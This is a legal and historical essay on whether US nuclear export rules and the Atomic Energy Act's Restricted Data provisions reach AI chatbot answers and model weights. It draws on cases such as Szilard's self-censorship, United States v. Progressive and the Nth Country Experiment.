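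In some middle cases, a company may help a safeguarded foreign power station assess its accident risks, even in a country that isn't on the approved list, if it notifies the Department 45 days ahead and waits for approval. The company needs a specific authorization if the training covers design principles or how to redesign the plant, and an engineer could move from risk assessment into those topics in a single afternoon.

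For enrichment and a few other processes, the Department also decides whether unpublished information counts as "sensitive nuclear technology", which brings further conditions. One test is whether the information is important to the receiving country in designing or operating a plant. Officials consider that country's existing knowledge and facilities, so they could decide differently about the same document for two buyers. Restricted Data, by contrast, is secret regardless of who asks for it.

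The Department of Energy has recently changed the list of approved countries but not the kinds of knowledge it controls. A September 2025 notice in the same series as the 2015 rule, *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities*, added the Philippines and Singapore. The Secretary added Thailand in April 2026, bringing the total to 51 destinations, according to the Department.

The program has published no guidance on AI. In 2026 its web page, the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Conference*, listed guidance documents, training materials and a policy framework on nuclear cooperation with China, but no title mentioned AI systems. According to the page, a covered transfer may be electronic or consist of passing on knowledge and expertise. A company that let a foreign engineer read controlled manuals on its server would therefore need the same authorization as one that mailed them to the engineer.

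### Foreign nationals inside the United States

Part 810 also covers transfers inside the United States. If an American company explains controlled reactor technology to a Chinese citizen in Ohio, the Department of Energy treats the conversation as an export to China. Export lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule does not count US permanent residents or people granted asylum in the United States as foreign nationals.

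Nuclear companies employ many foreign engineers, so the rule includes a general authorization for sharing controlled information with some of them. A foreign national qualifies if a US plant has cleared them for unescorted access, they sign a confidentiality agreement, and their employer files a report. If someone holds several citizenships, the Department considers all of them. Employing a foreign national does not by itself require permission, because the rule applies only when the job involves a transfer of controlled technology.

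AI companies also employ many foreign nationals, some of whom use models before the developer has released them or added all its safeguards. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that these employees could receive deemed exports from their employer's model. It recommends the plans that universities and defense contractors already use, which combine staff screening, access controls and logs. Its argument concerns the rules for military and dual-use technology, but an employee's questions about reactors would raise a similar issue under Part 810, although the employer would at least know who the employee is.

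In 2022, the Department of Energy could impose a civil penalty of up to $112,131 for a violation of Part 810. The maximum rises with inflation, and willful violators can go to prison. Small amounts of technology are not exempt, according to the Department's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016).

### What counts as public information

Part 810 does not apply to publicly available information, which it defines as "information in any form that is generally accessible, without restriction, to the public". It also excludes technology that is published or prepared for publication, and the results of fundamental research. These exclusions serve the same purpose for American reactor know-how as the public-domain exemption in the suppliers' guidelines.

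Many of the Department's examples are straightforward. Magazine articles, books and talks at open meetings are public, but information that a company shares only with customers who promise not to pass it on is not public. A foreign visitor may tour a working reactor if the tour shows only what any member of the public could see. University research is exempt if the researchers are free to publish it, but not if a corporate sponsor may first edit it to protect the sponsor's trade secrets.

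The hardest example for AI concerns a company that wants to give seminars to a foreign customer using only information from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public databases. The Department of Energy answers that Part 810 does not cover published information, but warns that "interpretation or analysis" of public information may be covered if the interpretation is not itself public.

Before 2015 the regulation itself contained a firmer version of this warning. The older text, reproduced by the law library Chan Robles, excluded from public information any "technical embellishment, enhancement, explanation or interpretation" that was not itself public. The 2015 rule replaced the definition and omitted those words. This arguably removed the restriction, although the Department's later answer about seminars suggests that the staff who run the program think it still applies. But that answer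 uses the word "may", and such guidance does not bind the Department. Only a written interpretation by its General Counsel does, unless the Secretary authorizes another in writing.

The difference matters a great deal for a language model, because explaining and interpreting public text is most of what it does.

### When a chatbot answers a foreign user

A technician abroad might ask an American company's chatbot for help with a faulty coolant pump at a nuclear power station. The model runs on the company's servers in the United States and would answer from public text it learned in training. The pump is part of the reactor's main coolant circuit, so repairing it counts as "use" under Part 810. The rule defines assistance to include instruction and consulting, and assistance can be given in an electronic reply.

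Beyond that point the rule is less clear, first about who made the transfer. Part 810 applies to "persons", which include individuals, corporations and government bodies. A computer program is none of these, so if anyone exported the answer, it was presumably the company that runs the chatbot. Just Security reaches the same conclusion for the Commerce Department's regulations, which define the exporter as the party with authority to control the sending. The foreign user is the recipient, and the company decides who can use the chatbot and which safeguards to apply.

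That analysis does not automatically apply to Part 810. The Commerce regulations exclude technology that the Department of Energy controls, as Mondaq's *Nuclear Export Controls* notes, and Part 810 covers people who "directly or indirectly engage or participate" in producing nuclear material abroad. A company could argue that it is not participating in such production when its product answers a stranger's question about a pump. The Department could reply that "indirectly" is broad, and that it already treats simply telling a foreign national about controlled reactor technology as an export. The Department probably has the better argument where the answer contains real, unpublished know-how, but no published decision has tested it.

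On this view, the company exports the answer, not the model, whose parameters never leave its servers. The pump question therefore differs from the case that *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes, in which the US government required a license in 2026 before any transfer of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to foreigners.

The next difficulty is the public-information exclusion. It plainly applies if the chatbot quotes a published manual it found online. It very likely still applies if the chatbot restates the manual in simpler words, because the definition covers information "in any form" and it would be odd if rephrasing a fact made it no longer public.

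The answer about the pump may go further. The model combines general facts about pumps with the symptoms the technician describes to suggest a likely cause. That diagnosis may never have been published, even if every fact behind it is public. This looks much like the interpretation that the Department warned about. A human consultant who gave the same diagnosis to a foreign power station would have reason to ask the Department first, and there seems to be little reason to treat a company that sells it through a chatbot more leniently.

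Just Security makes a similar case about the exclusions in the military and dual-use rules. It argues that a model can combine scattered facts into something no source contains, that some training text may not meet the legal tests for publication, and that an answer written for one user is not published just because anyone can use the chatbot. The argument about training text has less force under Part 810, which, unlike the military rules, does not require public information to have been published through particular channels. The argument about answers written for one user is open to challenge, because an answer that anyone in the world could reliably get by asking the same question could fairly be called generally accessible. But chatbots do not reliably give the same answer to the same question, and an answer based on a user's private description of a fault is even harder to call public.

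Just Security also reports an experiment in which the Law Reform Institute and an expert in the military export rules questioned models from four leading American developers about several kinds of defense equipment. They did not try to get around the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right, and the Institute did not disclose which categories it tested. The result makes it plausible that models can produce export-controlled information in other fields, but the experiment did not assess answers under Part 810.

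Even if the rules clearly applied, a chatbot company would struggle to follow them. It would need to know each user's citizenship and immigration status, which users can misstate. Under a general authorization, it would still have to report what it transferred. Part 810 is designed for companies that know their customers and can describe the project in an application, but a chatbot may answer thousands of strangers before anyone at the company reads any of the conversations.

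Under the rule's wording, a developer whose model explains published reactor engineering to foreign users has a strong case that the exclusion covers it. The case is weaker if the model solves a particular plant's problem. It is weakest for unpublished analysis of an enrichment process, because the company would need specific authorization for every country and could not rely on the approved list. These are inferences from rules written for people and firms. A developer wanting a firmer answer could ask the Department's General Counsel for a binding interpretation, and the Department normally replies within 30 days.

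## Can secrecy hold once the facts are public?

Export rules exempt published technology, so they do little to restrict facts already in print. Classification law has no such general exemption, and American officials have sometimes tried to keep control of nuclear information that outsiders had found or pieced together. Secrecy has worked better for results that never left a small group. The standard example is a measurement that physicists in New York withheld in 1940, before any law required it.

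### How physicists censored themselves

The idea of keeping nuclear research secret came from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis. From 1933 onward he worried that a nuclear chain reaction might make enormously powerful bombs possible. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien.

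News that uranium atoms could split reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep research on the subject quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered publication a basic duty of science.

Szilard and a few friends nearly succeeded that spring anyway. Under their plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the editors would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would receive private copies. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to hold back future work. The editor of the *Physical Review*, which handled nearly all important American physics papers, also joined.

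The plan also needed Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, and they refused. As far as they knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and they doubted that everyone would keep to it. If someone else published first, they might lose the credit and further research funding. They did not believe that private copies would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. Because of a mistaken press release, they also believed that American scientists had already announced the key result. In April 1939 they published an estimate suggesting that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began officially supported research.

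The outbreak of war made physicists more willing to keep quiet. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors in February 1940. That spring Fermi and his colleague Herbert Anderson made the measurement that favored graphite, a form of carbon, for reactors. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish it, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist who had judged secrecy hopeless a year earlier, made the same request, and Fermi agreed. Louis Turner of Princeton also held back a paper predicting the element later named plutonium.

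One important clue to plutonium did get out in June 1940, when the *Physical Review* printed a discovery by two Berkeley physicists. According to Weart, they had not seen its connection with fission. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* reports that the publication annoyed some British scientists so much that their embassy officially protested.

The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, who was asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee released harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Within a few weeks it controlled publication of all American work on fission, without government participation. Researchers at the University of California discovered plutonium that December and submitted their findings to the *Physical Review*, but the details did not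 appear until after the war, according to a 2021 review in *Inference* of Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data*.

The scheme worked partly because few people had to agree to it. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of the physicists knew one another. Breit promised that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates, so authors gave up less by staying silent. The secret also had to be kept for only a few years.

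The lack of published research was itself a clue, though. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes a Soviet expert who noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus appeared in American journals in 1940 and 1941, and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret. Secrecy also hurt the American program. The chairman of the government's uranium committee failed to circulate an early British report on whether a bomb was feasible, and Breit was secretive about some of the research he coordinated. According to the same history, the two men probably delayed the American bomb significantly.

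### Did the missing measurement matter?

On the traditional account, German physicists gave up on graphite because of a measuring error, which they might have discovered if they had seen Fermi's figure. Weart writes that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this account. They reexamined the German wartime reports and recalculated the results with modern data. They conclude that the German physicists were right that the graphite they had was too impure to be practical. Germany lacked the high-quality raw material to make purer graphite, and its steel industry needed what was available. When the army reviewed the nuclear program in early 1942, it was looking for work that would produce results during the war, and graphite did not meet that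 requirement.

American physicists also nearly gave up on graphite. According to Park and colleagues, they seriously considered alternatives until they found an unusually pure raw material in Pennsylvania. Fermi didn't have the right answer in 1940 either. Physicists on both sides relied on the same inaccurate earlier measurement, and errors in Fermi's experiment probably made his result look better than it should have.

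If Park and colleagues are right, the withheld figure would not have given Germany a reactor, though it might have encouraged German physicists to spend longer on unsuitable graphite. The argument from materials is strong because it does not depend on what anybody believed at the time. It does not settle what would have happened if an American success had persuaded the German army to give the work a higher priority, but doing so would have required resources the army was already short of.

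Turner's withheld paper may be a better example of a secret that mattered, since Weart thinks it could have been an essential clue for Germany and others. But the Berkeley article had already published part of that clue. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of a study of Szilard, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project, on average across the ways events might have gone. It adds that this may have made little difference, because the German program fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

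Szilard could not have known any of that in 1940. Given what he did know, withholding the measurement was a sensible precaution with modest drawbacks. The episode shows that a small group can keep a new result secret for several years, but it is much weaker evidence that such secrecy changes who gets a bomb.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979, the government tried to stop Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. He had worked this out by interviewing scientists and Department of Energy employees and gathering public information, and he maintained that everything he used came from unclassified sources. He wrote the article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, whose editors wanted to show that nuclear secrecy was both oppressive and ineffective. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born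 Secret”?* uses the case as a model of how information can become secret when somebody puts it together.

On February 27 the magazine gave the Department of Energy the manuscript to check for technical accuracy. Two officials concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data. The Department offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could be published. The editors declined, and the government sued on March 8. Judge Robert Warren describes these exchanges in the findings of his decision in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979).

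The editors argued that any diligent person could find the information and that other countries already had it or could get it. They also relied on the First Amendment, which makes it very hard for the government to obtain a prior restraint, a court order forbidding publication in advance.

The government answered that some of the material had never been published. More broadly, it argued that even public-domain information could be censored if somebody combined it in a way that threatened immediate and irreparable harm. It saw the danger in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". In March 1979 the lawyer James Goodale quoted a government brief in a New York Law Journal column. In the brief, the government argued that even if parts of the article were Morland's original work, they could still be Restricted Data, because Congress had meant such information to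 be "classified at birth".

Both sides filed sworn statements from eminent scientists. The physicist Hans Bethe supported the government. He stated that the public literature did not reveal the concepts Morland described, and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons program knew them. An expert for *The Progressive* used as one of his sources a Bethe article that the Atomic Energy Commission had asked *Scientific American* to cut in 1950. Warren considered appointing independent experts to advise him but decided they would only add more opinions to those he had.

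He granted a preliminary injunction, which barred publication until a full trial. He found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that were not public. He accepted that parts of the disputed material had appeared in scattered public sources, but found Morland's account more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than any of them.

Warren did not have to decide whether a combination of public facts alone could count as a secret, because he believed that some of the concepts were new. People still often describe the case as one about a secret made entirely of public facts. His opinion does support the government's broader argument, especially where he says that even public information had required skill to assemble.

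Judge Warren reasoned that Morland had to recognize which information was relevant, ask the right questions and make educated guesses. He recalled that the British physicist G. I. Taylor had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. On this view, a capable and persistent person can learn something from public material that is not obvious to others who see it.

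Warren thought that building a hydrogen bomb required a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists and technicians, so the article would not let anyone build one in a basement. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner by steering it away from some unproductive approaches. To show how long such delays can last, he cited physicists of the late 1930s who overlooked, for about a year, a step in the reasoning about chain reactions that now seems elementary.

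He could not tell how likely that help was, so he compared the two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe press freedom, but a later court could correct the error. Wrongly allowing it might lead to a nuclear war that nobody could undo. This reasoning favors censorship whenever a judge can imagine a large enough disaster, however small its probability. It also assumes that an injunction would keep the information from other countries.

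Before issuing the order, Warren offered the parties a panel of five mediators: two scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. The magazine's editors and lawyers unanimously refused, according to a newspaper report that March, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*. Their principal lawyer told the court that their First Amendment rights were not negotiable. Warren then ordered the magazine to account for every copy of the article and keep Morland's notes in a safe place.

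### How the injunction collapsed

The lawsuit drew in people the order did not bind. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government research center, wrote to Senator John Glenn, identifying published sources that they believed already revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, he answered in a classified opinion that the defendants could not read.

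Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, then set out the supposed secret in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. The government obtained an order against *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley. Another newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, published the full letter on September 16. The Justice Department announced the next day that it was giving up both cases, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. By then *The Progressive* had spent $150,000 on lawyers. It published Morland's article in November.

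The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* on October 1, 1979, without an opinion on the merits. No appellate court ruled on whether the government can suppress a combination of public facts.

Warren accepted that parts of the disputed material had appeared before, but he found nothing that put them together correctly. The magazine thought the secret had been public all along, and its own account of the case, *Wrestling with Leviathan*, counts more than 25 earlier publications and broadcasts in the court record that had disclosed at least part of the material. That count doesn't show that any of them put the parts together correctly.

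The later disclosures may not have been fully independent. After the case collapsed, government nuclear experts were upset by what they believed were leaks from the secret court filings, according to a press report titled *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*. Energy Department officials seemed more interested in finding the source of the leaks than in prosecuting the Madison newspaper. The officials may have been wrong, and they had an obvious reason to prefer this explanation. But if leaks did help, Hansen's letter is weaker evidence that anyone could have found the secret in a library.

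The lawsuit helped everyone who was looking for the secret. Before March 1979, a reader of Morland's manuscript would have had to decide whether to believe a freelance writer with no weapons experience. The government then told a federal court that he had described something real and important. It could hardly have sued without saying so, and the suit kept the supposed secret out of print for only a little over six months.

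### Designs on paper

Morland wanted to explain an existing weapon, while others have tried to show that secrecy is futile by seeing how far outsiders can get on their own. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, by the historian Wellerstein (2012), describes an early attempt. Nine young physicists prepared a manuscript as a statement on the subject, and it soon became a test of how freely people could discuss nuclear matters.

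The Livermore weapons laboratory ran a more careful test between May 1964 and April 1967. In the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever country might be next to get the bomb, the laboratory paid three physicists to design a nuclear explosive. They had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. They could use only unclassified information and basic computing and technical support. They aimed to design a weapon that would give a small nation significant influence in its foreign relations if it built a few.

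The three put in about three person-years of work. Weapons experts at the laboratory reviewed the design and apparently judged it credible, though this is uncertain because the government has released the summary report only with heavy redactions. The government evidently still considers much of the report secret, even though it is about what people can learn from open sources.

This is strong evidence that, by the mid-1960s, public information was enough for trained physicists to produce a plausible design. It is weaker evidence about untrained people, since a doctorate in physics takes years and the three physicists had access to technical support. The reviewers judged only a paper design. The physicists did not have to obtain the special nuclear material, which is usually the hardest part, or make any components.

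In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, wrote a paper describing a bomb design based on public information. He wanted to show that the government should guard plutonium more carefully. He reasoned that if a below-average physics student like him could do it, "almost any intelligent person could". The physicist Freeman Dyson supervised the paper and gave it an A. A course grade is a lower standard than a review by a weapons laboratory, and nobody tested whether the design would work.

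Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified Phillips's paper and made it illegal to distribute, but accounts differ on whether officials ever did so. The question is hard to settle because, under the born secret doctrine, a paper containing Restricted Data would be secret without anyone deciding so. An official who warned Phillips not to circulate it might simply have been describing what he took the law to be. The paper is therefore a poor example of the government formally classifying a student's work, though it still reasonably illustrates what a motivated student could collect.

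Phillips argued for better control of plutonium, without which his design couldn't be built. He didn't propose to hide the physics, which he had shown a student could work out.

### Stolen designs and skilled people

Pakistan's enrichment program relied on more than public information. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor to URENCO, the European centrifuge consortium, and had access to secret design documents. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copied designs and a good knowledge of which companies supplied the industry. Even with these designs, equipment bought from firms in Europe and elsewhere, and a large technical staff, Pakistan needed years to produce highly enriched uranium.

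Khan's network later sold designs and equipment to other governments. Libya had bought both by the time it gave up its weapons program in 2003, but it had never brought an enrichment plant into operation. The documents the network sold had come from inside an industrial program, and no search of the public literature could have adequately replaced them. The relevant defenses were staff vetting, document control and export licensing, and they failed at several points.

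Libya's experience also fits an argument that the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi made in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Drawing on the history of weapons programs and the recollections of designers, they argued that designers depend on tacit knowledge, or judgment that no document fully contains. If all the designers stopped work and trained no successors, the ability to design weapons would fade even if every report survived. A later generation would have to reinvent much of it, so in a qualified sense people could "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

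Published facts are somewhat less worrying because a reader who lacks the judgment to apply them will make mistakes that the text does not warn against, and will need time to find them. The Soviet program took four years even with stolen documents, but it also had to build an industry, so missing skill alone can't explain the delay. Most comparisons between national programs have the same problem. Each program needed people, money, factories and material at once, so the effect of skill can't be separated from the rest.

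The Nth Country Experiment counts against a strong version of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge. Three people with no weapons experience, and no experienced designer to teach them, produced a design that experts apparently found credible. The argument still holds if the important tacit skills lie mostly in making, testing and judging a device, which the three never had to do. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, though it makes tacit knowledge a weaker barrier to design than to production.

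The need for tacit knowledge is also a less permanent barrier than it sounds. A government can hire people who have it, as Khan's career shows, and some of it eventually gets built into machines or written into manuals. Beginners can recover more by trial and error if they have enough time. As Warren's point about blind alleys suggests, a published explanation can also tell an already skilled team which approach to pursue, even though it won't teach anyone to machine a part. A short text might save such a team more time than an entire library would save a less capable one.

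### What the rules say about public facts

Under section 1045.60 of the Code of Federal Regulations, part of the Department of Energy's current classification rule, an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify Restricted Data. If the disclosure is "sufficiently authoritative or credible", a senior official in the Department examines whether to declassify the information, but may decide against it. A well-documented leak is thus more likely to lead to declassification than a reporter's guess, even if the guess is correct.

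Section 1045.65 sets out the Department's "no comment" policy. A person with access to Restricted Data who comes across it in a newspaper or on a website must not confirm or expand on it. They must not comment on whether the information is classified or technically accurate, even if they only suspect it is secret. According to the rule, a comment can do more damage than the original publication by pointing readers to the secret and confirming that it is accurate.

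In the *Progressive* opinion, Warren found that public information suggested several possible designs for a hydrogen bomb, but that no public source correctly described the type the United States used. The incorrect designs make the correct one harder to identify, so an expert who publicly corrected just one of them would narrow the choice. A lawsuit can do the same, and the government's decision to sue *The Progressive* is hard to reconcile with the policy it follows now.

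The policy makes it harder for careful outsiders to avoid publishing something dangerous, because they cannot ask a cleared friend whether a particular paragraph is a problem. They do have an official route, since the rule directs anyone with material that may contain Restricted Data to have the Department review it before public release. But the government took *The Progressive* to court after the magazine sent in its manuscript, which probably did little to encourage others to submit theirs.

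According to the rule, public sources may contain information that is still secret. A cleared employee who copies such information into a report must have the report reviewed, even if the passage came from a magazine anyone can buy.

Wide circulation counts against classifying information for the first time, but it does not declassify information that is already classified. A developer that finds a document on the web therefore can't infer that the government regards its contents as unclassified, and an expert with a clearance isn't free to tell the developer informally whether they are.

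### When public facts become a secret together

Section 1045.130 allows reviewers to classify a document in which every individual fact is open. The rule distinguishes two situations, association and compilation.

Association can involve as few as two facts. If unclassified facts "combined in a specific way result in a classified statement", a trained reviewer may classify the document that combines them. For example, a company might publish the names of its suppliers and a list of the parts it buys, but keep secret which supplier makes which part. Someone who correctly matched them would reveal the secret without using any confidential fact. The government made a similar argument about Morland's article, that the danger lay in concepts appearing together.

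A compilation brings together many, often similar, pieces of information, and their selection, arrangement or completeness may add enough value to justify classifying the whole. For example, a single delivery record might reveal nothing, but several years of records could show how much a factory produces. A reviewer may classify such a collection if a classification guide covers it. If no guide does and the collection involves Restricted Data, only the Director of the Office of Classification can decide whether to classify it.

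The distinction affects how people handle the documents. When reviewers mark an association passage by passage, they must give each associated piece the classification of the combined statement. They may never mark a compilation this way because no single passage contains the secret, which also means that deleting one sentence can't make the document safe.

The rule is much clearer about who decides whether a collection is sensitive than about what they should look for. It sets no number of facts at which a collection becomes sensitive and no test for how much value the arrangement must add. A reviewer with the right guide may know, but outsiders can't read the guides, and they can't tell whether a collection is sensitive from the fact that each source is open.

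These provisions may also need renewing. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set out expiry dates for many of its regulations, including Part 1045. The rule was to take effect on July 13, 2026, unless significant objections arrived by June 29. Part 1045 would then lapse after five years unless the Secretary extended it. Most of the other regulations on the list got one year, but the Department gave these classification rules five because they help to protect its people, materials and information. If Part 1045 lapsed, Restricted Data would still exist under the Atomic Energy Act, but the published tests for deciding what belongs in it would be gone.

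Classifying a compilation works best inside an organization that controls the document. A laboratory can lock a sensitive collection in a safe and let only cleared staff read it, even though each piece of information in it is also available in libraries. The collection is worth protecting because it saves a reader the work of finding the pieces, checking them and recognizing which ones matter. That work, along with the design itself, took the Livermore physicists about three person-years.

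When all the parts of a secret are public, only the labor of putting them together protects it, and that protection weakens as more people gain the skill or help to do the work. In 1940, a rival who wanted to repeat Fermi's experiment needed a laboratory and a supply of graphite. Anyone who wanted to follow Morland needed some physics, patience and people willing to answer questions. The government could order one magazine not to print his article, but it could not stop other people from working through the same sources, and once one of them published, nobody else had to repeat the work.

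## Does the Atomic Energy Act apply to what a model writes?

The government sued *The Progressive* under provisions of the Atomic Energy Act that are still in force and do not exempt text produced by a computer program. Zhang and Henderson of Princeton University argued in 2025 that the Act may already cover what AI models write, and perhaps some of the models themselves. No court has considered the question, so the analysis starts with the wording of the offenses.

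### The offenses

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, someone without official ties who communicates Restricted Data commits a crime only if they do so with a certain state of mind. A separate offense covers people with official ties.

| Offense | Who can commit it | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data (§ 2274(a)) | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage for a foreign nation | Life in prison, a $100,000 fine, or both |
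| Communicating Restricted Data (§ 2274(b)) | Anyone | Reason to believe someone will use the data in either way | Ten years, a $50,000 fine, or both |
| Acquiring Restricted Data (§ 2275) | Anyone | The same intent as in § 2274(a) | Life in prison, a $100,000 fine, or both |
| Disclosing Restricted Data to an unauthorized person (§ 2277) | Present and former federal employees, contractors and licensees, and the staff of those firms | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data are restricted and the recipient unauthorized | A $12,500 fine |

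Section 2274 applies to people who have the data "lawfully or unlawfully" and in almost any form. It lists a "model", by which Congress in 1954 presumably meant a physical one, but it also lists "information", so a computer file is not exempt. The section has no exception for facts already in print, and the foreign nation that gains an advantage does not have to be hostile.

Under the U.S. Code, prosecutors have ten years to bring charges for communicating or acquiring the data. They needed the express direction of the Attorney General until Congress removed that requirement in 1990, according to an amendment note in the Code.

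Zhang and Henderson concentrate on the offenses that involve harm to the United States, but the last offense in the table may also fit AI companies. It requires no harmful purpose, and it covers contractors of any federal agency. Several of the largest American developers have sold their models to federal agencies, so read literally, the offense covers them and their employees. Congress was surely thinking of people who learn secrets through government work, and a court might limit the offense to them. The company would also have to communicate the data "knowingly", and the fine is trivial for a company that large.

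If the Department of Energy judges that somebody "has engaged or is about to engage" in a violation of the Act, the Attorney General can ask a court to forbid it, though the judge may refuse. This power, in section 2280 of the U.S. Code, also covers violations of regulations and orders under the Act. Zhang and Henderson add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to evaluate a model they suspected of revealing nuclear secrets.

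### Who communicates, and what the developer knew

Zhang and Henderson argue that, under the born secret doctrine, it is no defense that a model worked out a secret from public text. They compare such a model to Morland, who wrote the hydrogen bomb article, and see a "high chance" of liability even for an answer synthesized from public sources.

The Act punishes "whoever" communicates the data. As under the export rules, that is most likely the company that runs the model. But nobody at the company has read the answer, and the user may have done much of the work by supplying background and correcting mistakes. A user who posts the answer online is more clearly communicating it than the company was. Merely receiving the answer violates section 2275 only if the user has a harmful intent. With an open-weight model, a user can get the answer on a private computer without the developer sending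 anything. The developer could then be liable only for releasing the weights.

Zhang and Henderson cite developers' public warnings as evidence of what developers know. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it believed the world was "substantially closer" to models posing real risks in fields that include nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson also argue that Judge Warren, in the *Progressive* case, more or less assumed the magazine had reason to expect harm once the government had shown that the information was dangerous.

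This would be the hardest step to defend in a criminal case. Section 2274 refers to a belief that "such data will be utilized" for harm, which means particular data and an expected use, and a forecast about future models concerns neither. In Warren's case, the Department had already told the editors that parts of the manuscript were Restricted Data, a warning that a chatbot company normally doesn't get. Warren was also issuing a civil order, which doesn't require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

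The company's legal position is much worse if its own tests have produced a specific dangerous answer and it leaves the model in service unchanged. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against testing. Ignorance may not be a complete defense, since a jury could decide that the company had reason to believe something it chose not to look into, but test results would make the case easier to prove. Officials could also give the company this knowledge by writing to it about a particular kind of answer, and an injunction would then be a realistic prospect.

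Prosecution would also be awkward for the government. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how American law could restrict dangerous AI, note that a trial can expose more secrets than the original leak, so officials often handle leaks administratively. Even spies may be charged under laws other than the Atomic Energy Act. Ben-Ami Kadish, an American arrested in 2008 and accused of acting for Israel, had shared roughly 150 documents, including Restricted Data on nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher consider this a plain violation of the Act, but prosecutors charged him with espionage.

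### Whether someone must classify the answer first

The offenses do not mention any official decision to classify the data. The Department's own rule, however, requires a decision signed by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary before the Department classifies privately generated information. If a model repeats a secret from a leaked document in its training data, the information is already classified and no new decision is needed. If the model works out something new, the rule seems to apply, and the company could fairly object that no one had signed such a decision. Without access to the classification guides, the company could not tell which case it was in.

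The *Progressive* decision, a preliminary order that no higher court ruled on, settles little of this. Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that it isn't binding, and Mark and Scher describe it as the only case in which a court squarely addressed born secrets. With no other case to turn to, a later judge would have to consider it but could disagree with it. The order also left open whether combining only public facts can produce a secret.

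"High chance" therefore seems too confident. The Act is broad enough to cover some model output, and the government could plausibly get an injunction against a specific weapon-design answer after alerting the company to it. A conviction seems unlikely if nobody at the company foresaw the answer. The Act is hardly relevant to most questions about reactors or the general theory of enrichment.

### Could the weights themselves be secret?

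Zhang and Henderson go further with open-weight models. They argue that if the public can retrieve nuclear information from the weights, the model may be "born secret" from the moment training encoded that information, or perhaps only the weights responsible for it would be. But if a developer can stop a model from revealing the information, the outputs might be secret while the model itself is not.

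This distinction is hard to reconcile with the definition of Restricted Data, which depends on what the data concern, not on how well anyone guards them. If a model's weights contain Restricted Data, they contain it even when they stay on the developer's own server. The difference between open and closed models makes more sense as a difference in what the developer communicates, because publishing the weights discloses everything in them, while a company that keeps them private discloses only the model's answers.

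It is also unclear when weights contain a secret. A model that can recite a classified passage contains it in a fairly ordinary sense. A model that could, with enough prompting, work out a secret from the physics it was trained on is more like the three young physicists at Livermore, who produced a secret design from an unclassified education. Most of the worrying cases probably fall between these two. Classifying only the offending weights would be impractical, because the same parameters help the model do many other things and nobody can cleanly separate out the nuclear content.

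If the argument succeeded, everyone who had downloaded the model would possess Restricted Data, most of them without knowing it. An injunction could stop an imminent release but would do little after it. Zhang and Henderson therefore want the government to publish thresholds and a clear process for evaluating models before release, especially for smaller developers that have no informal contacts in Washington. They end by questioning whether restricting information is the right tool if an average person will soon have a model that can reconstruct nuclear secrets.

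### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government, not private companies, so a statute or court order forbidding a model from answering nuclear questions needs a constitutional justification, but a developer's own decision to decline them does not. Mark and Scher consider separately how the Constitution treats a model's weights and the text it generates.

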